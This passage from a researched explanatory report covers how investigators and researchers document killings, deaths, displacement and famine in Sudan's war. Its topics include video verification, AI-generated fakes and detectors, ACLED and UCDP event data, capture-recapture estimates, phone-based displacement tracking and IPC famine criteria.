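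The RSF published footage of him entering a prison cell, but the footage cannot show whether he stayed there. Thirteen sources told Reuters that he had since been released, which the RSF denies.

### What investigators never see

Online investigators can find footage of a killing only if someone filmed it, could upload the file and wanted others to see it. The 16 men near the wall account for well under one per cent of the more than 6,000 killings that the UN human rights office documented over three days. For most of the others, either nobody filmed the killing or the footage never became public.

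Fighters also chose what to film, so the number of clips is a poor basis for ranking the crimes in El Fasher. They filmed victories, captives and bodies because they had an audience for them. Middle East Eye's *RSF fighters film themselves massacring Sudanese fleeing el-Fasher* found a TikTok account attributed to one such fighter, Abu Lulu, with 144,300 followers. Fighters had less reason to post crimes that would embarrass them even among supporters. Sudan War Monitor's *No Exit from El Fasher* describes systematic sexual violence, documented partly through survivors' testimony. OHCHR warns that such violence often happens in private, and that women who share a phone with male relatives may not discuss it online. Amnesty International accordingly used 247 interviews alongside 89 videos in its 2026 report on North Darfur.

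A communications blackout makes the sample more lopsided. According to BBC's *'Our job is only killing'*, very little information left El Fasher for months before it fell, and then fighters' videos appeared within hours of the army's collapse. The fighters evidently had a connection when most residents did not. They also took phones from people who fled, which removed cameras and recordings. A chart of videos per month would make much of the siege look quiet, and databases of violent events that draw on such posts can contain the same error.

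Sometimes evidence exists but stays private. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Kutum massacre*, a near-total internet blackout had made reports of massacres by the RSF impossible to prove until journalists obtained unpublished execution videos. In other cases, people post little once one side has won. By February 2026 the Centre for Information Resilience had found very little new open-source material from El Fasher, while RSF channels had published clips of residents, possibly coerced, praising the fighters. Neither the lack of new material nor the praise is good evidence that the city was safe.

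### AI-generated footage

RSF supporters shared AI-generated pictures of Abu Lulu as an airline pilot and as a copper statue to celebrate him, not to fool anyone. Some misinformation about the war involves no AI. EBU's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes social media users who zoomed in on Google Maps after the Yale findings and claimed to have found more bodies and bloodstains, although the map's images are often months or years old.

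Realistic fakes are still a serious problem because people can't reliably recognise them. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frames of 1,830 real crisis clips and used nine video generators to continue them. Twenty reviewers then judged real and generated clips without knowing which were which. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) ran a similar test with untrained viewers and other kinds of footage.

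| Test | Clips | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Real | 72% |
| Liang and colleagues | Generated, all nine programs | 60% |
| Liang and colleagues | Generated by Seedance 2.0 | 41% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Real | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Generated from a still image | 79% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Generated from text alone | 43% |

The results vary so much between programs that none of these figures is a safe guide to how well next year's fakes will be detected. False alarms are as troubling as misses, because they cast suspicion on genuine evidence. Reviewers in the crisis test misjudged 23 per cent of real clips as AI-generated. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clips from a war are fake. Reviewers with the same error rates would flag about 30 of the fakes and 217 real clips, so only one flag in eight would be correct.

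Software did no better. Liang and colleagues scored seven conventional detectors by how often they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the detectors' average score ranged from 44 to 57 per cent, depending on which generator made the fakes. AI models that two research teams had trained to detect fakes caught 46 per cent of them in their original form. They caught 1.4 per cent after the researchers recompressed the clips, halved their resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge, as might happen on social media.

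Checking where and when a video was filmed gives only limited protection against fakes. A fake that starts from a real frame has a real background, so an investigator could geolocate it correctly and find that its shadows fit. A forger can't easily supply supporting evidence from outside the clip. To fake the fight at the earth wall, someone would have needed consistent footage from several cameras, wrecks in a satellite image and survivors with matching accounts. A single clip of an event inside a building that left nothing visible from above would be far easier to forge.

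### AI models that find locations

AI models are more useful for suggesting where a picture might come from. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models with web search, and the best reached an average accuracy of 56 per cent. Scores in some regions were up to 42.7 per cent higher than in others. In a 2025 Bellingcat test carried by GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, the expensive GPT-5 Pro located five difficult photographs no more accurately than an older, smaller model. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that chatbots were better at finding locations than dates, and that one wrong conclusion often led to others.

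Newer models still struggle to check a claim that someone else has made. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, showed five models street photographs from 30 cities and asked whether each came from within 150 metres of a stated place. They measured performance as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that a model accepts, *F* is the share of false claims that it accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0. None reached 1 at the precision that practical use requires. At a score of 1, a model with no leaning towards yes or no would still accept 31 per cent of false claims. The models were also overconfident: they put their confidence at 80 per cent or more in 84 per cent of the cases where they accepted a false claim.

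In a second task the researchers gave the models a true but vague hint about the location. When the photograph contained few clues, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the hint was, which suggests that the models were largely repeating the hint. They could repeat a misleading caption in the same way, and the caption on the university video from El Fasher was wrong by only 300 metres. Darfur is probably harder for the models than the tourist cities in the test. An investigator can reasonably ask a model for places to look, without giving it the caption, and then compare each suggestion with satellite images.

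## Counting violent events from news and local reports

A verified video documents one incident, but researchers need records of thousands, in a common format, to judge whether violence is spreading or which armed group kills the most civilians. Two projects supply much of this data. ACLED publishes new records every week for every country. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes a yearly dataset of deadly events going back to 1989 and provisional monthly records.

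### From a report to a row

UCDP's coders begin each month by searching a news archive for words such as "kill", "massacre" and "wounded". Most of what they read comes from large news agencies and the BBC's translations of local media. For Sudan they add Sudan Tribune, Radio Dabanga, UN reports and the work of human rights groups. They then run a second round of searches on doubtful cases, including conflicts a few deaths short of inclusion in the dataset.

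Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, and at least one person dies as a direct result. Two more rules narrow the field:

- Named actor. An attack on civilians counts only if the attacker is a government or a group that has announced a name for itself. UCDP relaxes this rule for fights between two informal groups, such as ethnic communities.
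- Death threshold. A pair of opponents, or a group that attacks civilians, enters the dataset only if the violence kills at least 25 people in some calendar year. UCDP then adds the same actors' events from quieter years.

ACLED includes far more. Its six event types are battles, explosions and other remote violence, violence against civilians, riots, protests, and "strategic developments" such as looting or mass arrests. It sets no minimum number of deaths. If nobody knows who the attackers were, its researchers enter "Unidentified Armed Group". They read sources in more than 75 languages and receive reports from local partner organisations. They use social media only when they know the source or have checked its quality.

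The projects also handle uncertainty differently. UCDP grades how precisely each location is known, from 1 (an exact town or village) and 2 (within 25 km of one) up to 6 (somewhere in the country), and uses 7 for events at sea or in the air. ACLED has three grades. UCDP gives low, best and high estimates of deaths, whereas ACLED gives one number and uses the lowest when reports conflict. When a report is vague, UCDP records "dozens" of deaths as 24 and "hundreds" as 200, while ACLED records them as 12 and 100.

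In an invented example, a radio station reports that gunmen on motorcycles attacked a market 10 km outside a town in North Kordofan on Tuesday and killed dozens of civilians. Nobody knows who the gunmen were. ACLED can add a row for the attack that week, but UCDP cannot add one until a source names the attackers. Two months later, a UN report blames the RSF.

| Field | ACLED, from the radio report | UCDP, after the UN report |
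|---|---|---|
| Type | Violence against civilians (attack) | One-sided violence |
| Attacker | Unidentified Armed Group (Sudan) | Rapid Support Forces |
| Place | The town's coordinates, grade 2 of 3 | The town's coordinates, grade 2 of 7 |
| Deaths | 12 | 24 (best estimate) |

For two months, ACLED lists 12 deaths from the massacre and UCDP lists none. After that, UCDP has the higher figure, although ACLED would presumably correct the attacker's name and might revise its toll. If the gunmen had wounded people without killing anyone, only ACLED would ever record the attack.

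Row counts in the two datasets are also hard to compare. When a report says that three days of fighting killed 12 people, ACLED records three events with four deaths each, while UCDP records one event with a start and end date if its coders cannot separate the clashes.

### Disagreements between the datasets

*In Data We Trust* (Eck, 2012) compared ACLED's and UCDP's African records for 1997 to 2010. ACLED had 34,742 violent events and UCDP had 11,418. For Sudan, the figures were 2,559 and 1,350. Eck then checked one year of records from each of two countries against the source text the coders had kept.

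| Records | Events | Events with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, Algeria 1997 | 116 | 52% |
| UCDP, Algeria 1997 | 128 | 5% |
| ACLED, Burundi 2000 | 496 | 25% |
| UCDP, Burundi 2000 | 188 | 2% |

Many of ACLED's errors were in locations. In one case, the coder chose a village with the right name but in the wrong province, about 150 km away. More often, coders marked a location as exact when it was reported only as "near" a town. This makes rural violence appear to have happened in towns, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that fighting clusters along roads or in densely populated areas.

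Eck worked in the department that runs UCDP. She chose Algeria and Burundi because ACLED had kept enough text on those countries to check. ACLED now says it reviews its data in several stages before publishing, so her percentages are a poor guide to its current records. Anyone who maps either dataset should still check the precision grades first.

Three ACLED researchers made their own comparison in 2023, between their dataset, UCDP's and two others (described in Öberg and Yilmaz 2025). For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP recorded 28, yet UCDP's total for all violent deaths was more than twice ACLED's. The two projects evidently disagreed much more about who was a civilian than about how many people had died.

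Öberg (2025) replied for UCDP that the comparison started from a false premise, because the datasets do not try to measure the same thing. ACLED favors broad rules, arguing that narrow ones can build a researcher's conclusion into the data. Both have a point. UCDP's rules suit someone studying whether wars are becoming deadlier worldwide, but in a collapsed state, where attackers often have no known name, they exclude many of the incidents that an observer most wants to know about.

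### Events that never reach the coders

Neither set of rules helps if the coders never hear of an event. Someone has to survive or witness it, reach a phone or a border, and convince a journalist or an aid worker. That person's account then has to appear in a source that the coders read. The chance of a record is the product of these steps, each one given that the step before it succeeded:

P(recorded) = P(witness) × P(contact) × P(belief) × P(pick-up).

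The following probabilities are invented, but they show how quickly small losses multiply.

| Step | City with phone service | Village in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A witness survives | 95% | 70% |
| The witness can contact someone outside | 90% | 20% |
| The listener believes the account | 80% | 60% |
| A source that the coders read carries it | 80% | 50% |
| The event enters the dataset | 55% | 4% |

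If 100 killings took place in each location, the dataset would contain about 55 from the city and 4 from the village, and the city would look 13 times as violent. If the village then regained phone service, so that 80 per cent of witnesses could contact someone, the dataset would contain about 17 killings there instead of 4. An analyst could easily mistake this for a fourfold rise in violence.

To measure the real bias, a researcher needs a second record that doesn't depend on the news. There is no such record for the wars in Sudan, but there is one for the war in Afghanistan, where American and allied forces logged nearly every insurgent attack in an internal database. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks were more likely to appear if the area had mobile phone coverage.

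This mattered for a debate about whether phones help insurgents organise. Places with phone coverage had more attacks in the news-based data, but coverage made no difference in the military data. Phones apparently affected which attacks journalists heard about, not how many took place.

Weidmann also proposed a check for countries without military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably reach the news with or without phones, so if an apparent effect of phones on violence comes from reporting, it should be smaller for larger attacks. He found this pattern when he applied the check to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who had done that study, responded with *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). Among other tests, they varied how the check ranked attacks with equal death tolls, and they found no sign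 of reporting bias. Whether reporting bias affected the African results is therefore unresolved, but their tests do not apply to the direct comparison in Afghanistan.

Weidmann described a separate test of accuracy in an article for the political science site Good Authority. He matched 1,077 deadly events from 2008 and 2009 that appeared both in the military database and in news reports coded by UCDP. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the military's GPS position, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. The casualty figures agreed in about half the cases. In the rest, the news figures were too high about as often as they were too low.

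This last finding, that journalists' errors roughly cancelled out, applies only to events that reached the news. Missing the attacks that no journalist reported can only make a total too low.

A newer study, *The underreported death toll of wars*, tries to estimate how many deaths UCDP misses by combining a survey of UCDP's own coders with a statistical model. For any UCDP death count, it gives a range of plausible true numbers, corrected for what the study calls an intrinsic tendency to underestimate. The coders know their sources well, but their answers are still expert judgement, and they have no way to check them against killings that went unreported.

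### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimation, which biologists use to count fish, offers a way to estimate the missing deaths. It needs at least two lists of named victims. Suppose one list has 400 names and another has 300, with 60 people on both. The first list therefore caught 60 of the 300 people on the second, or 20 per cent. If it also caught 20 per cent of all deaths, its 400 names imply a total of 2,000:

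*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The lists together name only 640 people (400 + 300 − 60), so 1,360 deaths are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If both compilers copy from the same Facebook page, the overlap grows, and with 120 shared names the estimate falls to 1,000. The overlap shrinks if one compiler works only in army-held districts and the other mostly in RSF-held ones. With 30 shared names, the estimate rises to 4,000.

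Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never meet. Suppose 1,000 people died in a city and 1,000 in villages that neither compiler could reach. The lists independently include 40 and 30 per cent of the city's deaths, so they again have 400 and 300 names, but with 120 in common. The formula gives 1,000, which is the city's toll but omits every death in the villages, because it cannot account for people who had no chance of being listed.

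Errors in matching names also distort the estimate. If a clerk misses 20 of the 60 true matches because of different spellings, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Mistaking two people with the same name for one person lowers it.

A third list helps researchers account for dependence between the lists. Each death then falls into one of eight groups, from "on all three lists" to "on none", and researchers can count every group except the last. They estimate that one with statistical models in which being on one list can raise or lower the chance of being on another. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, a study of the 2019 protests, included such models because two of its three lists had drawn on social media. These models still cannot count deaths that none of the lists could have recorded.

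### The Khartoum mortality study

The most ambitious use of this method in the current war is *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). The team compiled three lists of people who had died in Sudan between 15 April 2023 and 4 June 2024: one from a public survey on social media, one from a survey that respondents passed along private networks, and one from obituaries on about 150 social media pages. LSHTM's plan for the study, *Estimating conflict-attributable mortality in Sudan*, had called for four lists, including names gathered by civil society groups.

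The surveys had only 417 respondents, but together with the obituaries they produced 6,715 records. Merging duplicates left 4,884 people, of whom 2,718 had died in Khartoum State and had enough details for the analysis. The other states had too few names for an estimate.

Matching records was difficult because a Sudanese name is usually a chain of forefathers' names, and a few of those, such as Mohamed and Ahmed, are very common. The researchers scored each pair of similar records from 1 to 5 by how likely the two were to describe the same person. They then ran the whole analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing at random whether to count each doubtful pair as a match, with a probability based on its score.

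| Deaths in Khartoum State | Estimate | 95% interval | Share on none of the three lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 61,202 | 22,286–209,151 | 95% |
| Intentional injury | 26,024 | 12,571–58,704 | 93% |

The shares in the last column refer to the study's own lists. They do not mean that ACLED missed 95 per cent of deaths, because the study did not match the names on those lists to ACLED's events, most of which have no names. ACLED also does not try to count deaths from disease or hunger.

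The researchers compared totals instead. ACLED recorded 20,178 deaths for the whole of Sudan in the same period, fewer than the 26,024 violent deaths that the study estimated for Khartoum State alone. This suggests a serious undercount, but the comparison is uncertain. The lower end of the study's interval is well below ACLED's figure. The researchers also tried fixed rules for matching, and the rules they considered plausible gave estimates from about 7,000 to 26,000 violent deaths, so the main estimate is at the top of that range.

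A fairer comparison would use ACLED's figure for Khartoum alone, which EUAA's *Civilian casualties* gives as 2,127 deaths from February to November 2024, or about 210 a month. The study's main estimate is about 1,900 a month, and the figure of 7,000 is about 500 a month. The periods overlap by only four months, and the fighting in 2023 may have been deadlier, so dividing one rate by the other would not show what share of deaths ACLED recorded. ACLED probably missed a large share of the killings in the capital, but nobody can yet say whether it was half or nine-tenths.

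The estimate for all causes may be too low. It implies 9.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, against a pre-war national rate of 6.5. Subtracting the violent deaths leaves about 5.6 per 1,000, no higher than a normal peacetime rate, even though the city's hospitals had largely stopped working. Khartoum was healthier than the rest of Sudan before the war, and many women and children had left, which could explain some of the low rate. But the lists also had gaps. Children under 15 made up at most 5 per cent of the names on any list, which Dahab and colleagues call implausibly low. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* reports the same problem with lists from community informants.

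The study also left out missing people, some of whom must be dead. All three lists depended heavily on the internet, so a family with no internet access and no relatives abroad, like the villagers in the invented example, had little chance of appearing on any of them.

### Uses that survive the bias

Both projects warn against treating their figures as complete death tolls. ACLED calls fatality numbers the most biased and least accurate part of conflict reporting, and describes its own as indicative estimates that it revises when better information appears. Högbladh writes that UCDP aims to provide a consistent basis for comparing conflicts rather than the most complete picture of any one of them. These are reasonable defences of the datasets, but they rule out some common uses, such as quoting either total as the number of people a war has killed.

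The data is much better at showing that something happened. A row with several separate sources is good evidence of an attack, and it gives investigators dates and names to follow up. Satellite analysts can also use it to decide where to look, although the search area may be large. A circle with a radius of 15 km covers about 700 square kilometres, and in the Afghan test about half of the events were outside it. Agreement between ACLED and UCDP adds less confidence than it seems to, because both may have relied on the same news report.

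Large massacres are more likely to appear in the data than single killings, at least where survivors can report them. Trends within one area are fairly informative as long as phone service, access for journalists and the coders' sources stay the same. When those conditions change, an analyst can check whether the trend remains when only the deadliest events are counted, as Weidmann suggested.

Comparisons between areas need more caution, because violence is much easier to report from some areas than from others. If a district under a blackout has no recorded events for a month, the analyst should treat that month as missing data and look for other evidence, such as burned buildings in satellite images or accounts from people who have since crossed into Chad.

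## Tracking displacement and hunger through phones, platforms and surveys

Most people who survive an attack on their town leave it. To estimate how many have left and where they went, researchers can use phone company records, the audience figures that Facebook shows advertisers, or interviews with people in the places where the displaced arrive. Hunger is harder to measure from outside because it normally requires someone to weigh children in person.

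### From call records to people

When a phone makes a call, the network records which tower carried it. A tower covers between about 1 and 100 square kilometres, so the record gives a rough location. Researchers turn millions of these records into an estimate of movement in four steps:

1. The phone company replaces each number with a code, so that analysts can follow a phone without knowing whose it is.
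2. The analysts find each phone's usual tower, often the one it used most at night in the weeks before the crisis.
3. They look for phones that begin calling from another district and stay there for several days.
4. They divide the city's population by the number of tracked phones in it, which gives the number of people each phone stands for.

Suppose a company can track 100,000 phones in a city of one million people, so each phone stands for ten people. If 20,000 of those phones leave, the estimate is that 200,000 people have left.

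This assumes that people without phones left at the same rate as everyone else. If 60 per cent of residents own a phone and the rest left at half the rate, the true figure is

600,000 × 20% + 400,000 × 10% = 160,000,

and the estimate is 25 per cent too high. If only 30 per cent own a phone, the true figure is 130,000 and the estimate is 54 per cent too high. The records themselves can't reveal this error, because people without phones never appear in them.

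### Haiti after the earthquake

The use of phone records to track displacement began with the earthquake that struck Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, on 12 January 2010. Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements*, used records from Digicel, the country's largest phone company. They kept only SIM cards that had made a call in the six weeks before the earthquake and another in the last month of the study, which ended in June. The first condition excluded foreign relief workers and the second excluded lost or destroyed phones. That left 1.9 million SIM cards, of which about 810,000 were in the capital on the day of the earthquake, each representing 3.2 people.

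By 31 January, about 197,000 of the capital's SIM cards had left and not returned, which implied that 630,000 people had gone. But 120,000 others had moved in, so the city had lost a net 510,000 people, or 20 per cent of its population.

The team compared its results with two other sources. Haiti's civil protection agency, which had relied largely on counting buses and ships, had published a similar total but a very different list of destinations. Its estimates of arrivals in two provinces were almost certainly too low, because they were smaller than the number of SIM cards that had moved there. A later UN survey of 2,500 households in the capital found nearly the same split between provinces as the phone data. That agreement is good evidence about where people went, but the comparison did not test the total of 630,000.

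The first analyses of displacement using mobile phone data came too late to be of much use. *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data*, on the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, notes that relief workers in Haiti received them four months after the 2010 earthquake there. When cholera broke out in Haiti that October, Bengtsson and colleagues sent out movement data within 12 hours of receiving it. Members of the team founded Flowminder, a non-profit that does this work with phone companies in other countries.

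### Facebook users in Ukraine

Facebook's figures are available without an agreement with a phone company. An advertiser chooses a place, an age group and a sex, and Facebook estimates how many users fit. For example, *Using Facebook advertising data to describe the socio-economic situation of Syrian refugees* cites an estimate of 160,000 female users aged 13 and over in the South Governorate of Lebanon.

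*Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) used such figures to estimate the daily population of each Ukrainian region after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The researchers started from pre-war populations and tracked changes in the number of active users. They also used UN counts of people crossing the border, which helped to distinguish refugees from people who had moved within the country (Oxford Sparks, *Using social media activity to monitor and respond to population displacement*, 2023).

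The main difficulty is that people may change how often they use Facebook. A region might have one million people and 400,000 daily users before the war. If daily users fall to 300,000 and the same share of residents still logs on, 750,000 people remain. But if worried residents check Facebook more often, so that half of them log on each day, only 600,000 remain.

Leasure and colleagues estimated that 5.3 million people had left their home region for another part of Ukraine by 14 March. A telephone survey for the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, put internal displacement at about 6.5 million that week. The survey also counted people who had moved within their own region, so its figure should be higher. The comparison suggests that the Facebook estimate was roughly the right size, but it can't show how large the error was because the two figures counted different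 groups.

Choosing a baseline is another problem. In *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine*, Shibuya, Jones and Sekimoto (2024) used location data from phone apps and found that Kyiv had begun to lose people about five weeks before the invasion. An analyst who used the last month of peace as the baseline would have missed everyone who had left by then.

### When phones go silent

Haiti's network was working again within a few days, and most of Ukraine stayed online. In a collapsed state, a phone may disappear from the records because its tower has lost power, its battery is flat, a fighter has stolen it, or its owner has crossed a border or died.

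Suppose that of the 100,000 phones in the first example, 20,000 reappear in other cities, 50,000 stay where they were and 30,000 go silent. If the analyst assumes that the silent phones never left, the estimated share of people who left is 20 per cent. Dropping the silent phones, as the Haiti team did, raises it to 29 per cent, and assuming that they all left raises it to 50 per cent. The estimate of how many people left the city could therefore be anywhere from 200,000 to 500,000, even if phone owners are typical of the population.

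Shared phones add to the uncertainty. If a father takes the family's only phone to look for work, the data shows several people leaving, although his wife and children are still at home. Phone companies may also have no record of a phone that connects through a neighbour's Starlink satellite dish, because it doesn't use a local tower. Facebook can still count the user, but may put them in the wrong place if it relies on the dish's internet address.

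The methods also provide little information about people who don't move. A phone that stays at its usual tower might belong to someone living normally or to someone trapped in a siege.

### Privacy

Removing names from call records protects people less than it seems to. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. An armed group that knew where a doctor had been on four occasions could probably find the code that replaced the doctor's name in a leaked file, then trace the doctor's later movements in it.

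To protect privacy, phone companies usually keep the raw data on their own computers and give analysts only totals, such as the number of phones that moved from one district to another in a week. The totals exclude very small flows, since three phones might belong to one family. Facebook's advertising tool similarly shows researchers only audience estimates, not individual users.

These safeguards make it fairly hard to identify a person, but they don't protect groups. If most people fleeing a town belong to one ethnic group, their attackers could use an accurate map of where they went to find them. Publishing later or with less geographical detail reduces this risk but makes the map less useful for delivering food. Rules for researchers also can't restrain an armed party that controls the phone company, or anyone who buys location data from a broker, as the Yale lab did to follow phones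 from RSF bases.

### Counting arrivals in Sudan

The main displacement figures for Sudan come from IOM's Displacement Tracking Matrix. Its field staff interview informants in the places where displaced people arrive, such as camp leaders, officials and aid volunteers. They ask how many families have come, from where and when, and compare the answers with other sources where they can. This method covers people without phones and keeps working during a blackout if staff can still travel or reach an informant.

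Informants usually know the number of families better than the number of people. If they report 400 families in a village and IOM assumes five people in each, the count is 2,000 people. If the true average is six, there are 2,400. Informants may also exaggerate if they expect a higher count to bring more aid.

IOM counted 8,594,507 internally displaced people at 11,878 sites in October 2026, according to Radio Dabanga's *IOM* (2026). That was 26 per cent below the peak of about 11.58 million in January 2025 but 8,896 more than in September. The decline since the peak is much too large to be a counting error, and it fits with the more than 5.1 million returns reported in *Over 5.1 million return to Sudan as 8.6 million remain displaced* (Ali, 2026). The monthly rise is far less certain, because if informants had overcounted by an average of one person per site, the error would have been larger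 than the increase.

Reports sometimes confuse the number of people displaced now with the number who have ever fled. allAfrica's *200,000 Newly Displaced As Fighting and Floods Intensify* (2026) describes 8.6 million as the total who have fled since the war began, but IOM's count was almost three million higher in early 2025.

Displacement counts are least reliable where people are moving fastest. In mid-2025 IOM recorded about 60,000 displaced people in Melit, north of El Fasher. ReliefWeb's *Sudan Food Security Alert September 2025* (2025) calls this a likely underestimate because the population was so unsettled. IOM also estimated that 3,000 people fled the besieged town of Kadugli, in South Kordofan, over five days that August, but local estimates were much higher. Counts of arrivals also miss people who are still trapped in the town they want to leave.

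### What counts as a famine

Governments and aid agencies mostly judge hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale run by a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations. Phase 1 means that households can meet their basic needs, and Phase 3 is a crisis. A single household can be in Phase 5, which the IPC calls catastrophe. An area is in famine only if it passes three thresholds:

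| Outcome | Threshold | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 20% of households face an extreme lack of food | Interviews with households |
| Malnutrition | 30% of young children are acutely malnourished | Children's weight and height |
| Deaths | 2 per 10,000 people a day, or 4 per 10,000 children under five, excluding injuries | Interviews about deaths in the household |

In a town of 100,000 people, the threshold for deaths means 20 a day, or about 600 a month.

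To assess malnutrition, survey teams visit a random sample of households and compare each child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height:

*z* = (child's weight − median weight) / standard deviation.

A child with a score below −2 is acutely malnourished. In a healthy population, about 2 per cent of children score that low. If a team can't weigh and measure children properly, it can put a tape around their upper arms, which is quicker but identifies a somewhat different group as malnourished. The famine threshold for arm measurements is 15 per cent of children malnourished, and the IPC also requires evidence that the causes of malnutrition are rapidly getting worse.

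For deaths, interviewers ask who was living in each household at the start of a period and who has since died. The rate is

10,000 × deaths / (people × days).

If a survey covers 3,000 people over 90 days and finds 36 deaths, the rate is 1.33 deaths per 10,000 people per day. The famine threshold would require 54 deaths, so a difference of 18 deaths in the sample could decide the result. Surveys also miss deaths when a whole family has died, because nobody is left to report them.

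Where surveys are impossible, the IPC allows a weaker standard of evidence. According to its *Special Snapshot* on Sudan (2025), classifying a famine with "solid evidence" requires clear evidence on all three thresholds. Classifying one with "reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence on two, and analysts may infer the third from other information. An independent Famine Review Committee checks whether a proposed finding is plausible.

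The results can still be disputed. The IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza in August 2025, its first outside Africa. Dawn reported that the IPC had struggled to get data there and that Israel contested its findings, while other critics thought it was too slow to respond to such disasters.

### The evidence from El Fasher

In August 2024 the committee made its first famine finding of the current war, for the Zamzam camp just south of El Fasher. Part of the evidence on deaths came from satellite images of graves. TimesLIVE's *Global food monitor says famine has taken hold in Sudan's Darfur* (2024) describes a Reuters analysis which found that one Zamzam cemetery grew 50 per cent faster between 28 March and 3 May than in the preceding three and a half months. By the end of the year the famine had spread to two other camps and the wider El Fasher area.

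In 2025 the siege kept survey teams out of the city. The last malnutrition data collected inside is from March, and after that analysts relied heavily on data from children who had escaped. The first three results below come from ReliefWeb's alert and the last comes from the IPC's snapshot.

| Date in 2025 | Children | Method | Acutely malnourished |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Displaced children in El Fasher | Arm | 38% |
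| June | Refugees at the Chadian border, over 330 km away | Arm | 29% |
| July | Displaced children in Tawila, about 60 km away | Weight and height | 22% |
| Mid-October | New arrivals in Tawila from El Fasher | Not stated | About 75% |

The July figure is below the 30 per cent threshold for its method. Analysts assumed that children still in the city were worse off than those who had reached food and clinics. That is likely, but the children who escaped are not a random sample. The weakest may have died on the way or never set out, and the journey may have made others thinner.

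In the city, 87 per cent of households reported having no food at home, and sorghum and millet cost five to nine times as much as in Tawila.

Deaths were the least certain part of the case for famine. The Tawila survey found a rate of 1.33 per 10,000 people a day, below the famine threshold even with violent deaths included. The Yale lab's images showed El Fasher's graveyards expanding quickly between May and August, but analysts could not tell from the graves who had starved and who had died in the shelling. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is underway in Al-Fasher and Kadugli* (2025) acknowledges that no mortality data was available and that analysts inferred the death rate from the severity of hunger and malnutrition. FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning service, was itself offline for part of that year.

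On 3 November 2025 the IPC announced that El Fasher had been in famine in September, with reasonable evidence. The finding was probably right, since the siege had cut off almost all food and the malnutrition rate based on arm measurements in March was more than twice the famine threshold. But the announcement came eight days after the RSF captured the city.

### Other towns, and areas with no data

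The same announcement also classified Kadugli as in famine. An August assessment of households that had fled the town found that 34.7 per cent of children were acutely malnourished and 27 per cent of households reported very severe hunger. FEWS NET also cites a death rate of 67 per cent among patients admitted for malnutrition that month. That rate is a poor guide to deaths in the town as a whole, because admissions had fallen steeply as supplies ran out and the clinics may have been treating only the sickest children.

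There was no data on hunger, malnutrition or deaths in the nearby besieged town of Dilling, and the committee would not classify it. FEWS NET judged famine possible there because the two sieges were so similar. In the western Nuba Mountains around both towns, the IPC's own analysts proposed a famine classification, but the committee rejected it and recommended Phase 4.

Missing data can make a hunger crisis appear to shrink. The IPC counted 375,000 people in Phase 5 in September 2025 and projected 146,000 for February to May 2026. According to the snapshot, most of this drop came from leaving out places that were too volatile to classify, including El Fasher, Kadugli and Dilling. About 841,000 people lived in these places.

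El Fasher then dropped out of the classification because so many residents had fled or died. By December, its population was below 10,000, the minimum the IPC requires to classify an area, ReliefWeb reported. Many of the survivors were going hungry elsewhere in North Darfur. According to IPC (2026), an alert issued in February, December surveys found acute malnutrition in 52.9 per cent of children in Um Baru and 34 per cent in Kernoi, two remote areas near the Chadian border.

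The IPC stressed that this alert was not a famine classification, since malnutrition is only one of the three outcomes. In Melit in July 2025, 34 per cent of children were malnourished, but the death rate was 0.41 per 10,000 people a day, about a fifth of the famine threshold. In October 2026 the IPC issued another alert for Darfur and Kordofan, where drought was compounding the effects of the war. UN News reported malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent in two camps in South Darfur. Both rates exceed the famine threshold for malnutrition, but they do not establish a famine without equally good evidence on food and deaths.

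## Checking where aid goes without being there

Hunger surveys and displacement counts help aid agencies decide where to send food. The agencies and their donors then need to know whether it reached the right people. In a collapsed state, they often have to judge this from partners' reports, phone calls, photographs and what is on sale at market stalls. Aid workers call it diversion when aid ends up with someone else, whether through theft, bribery or force.

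### From the port to the household

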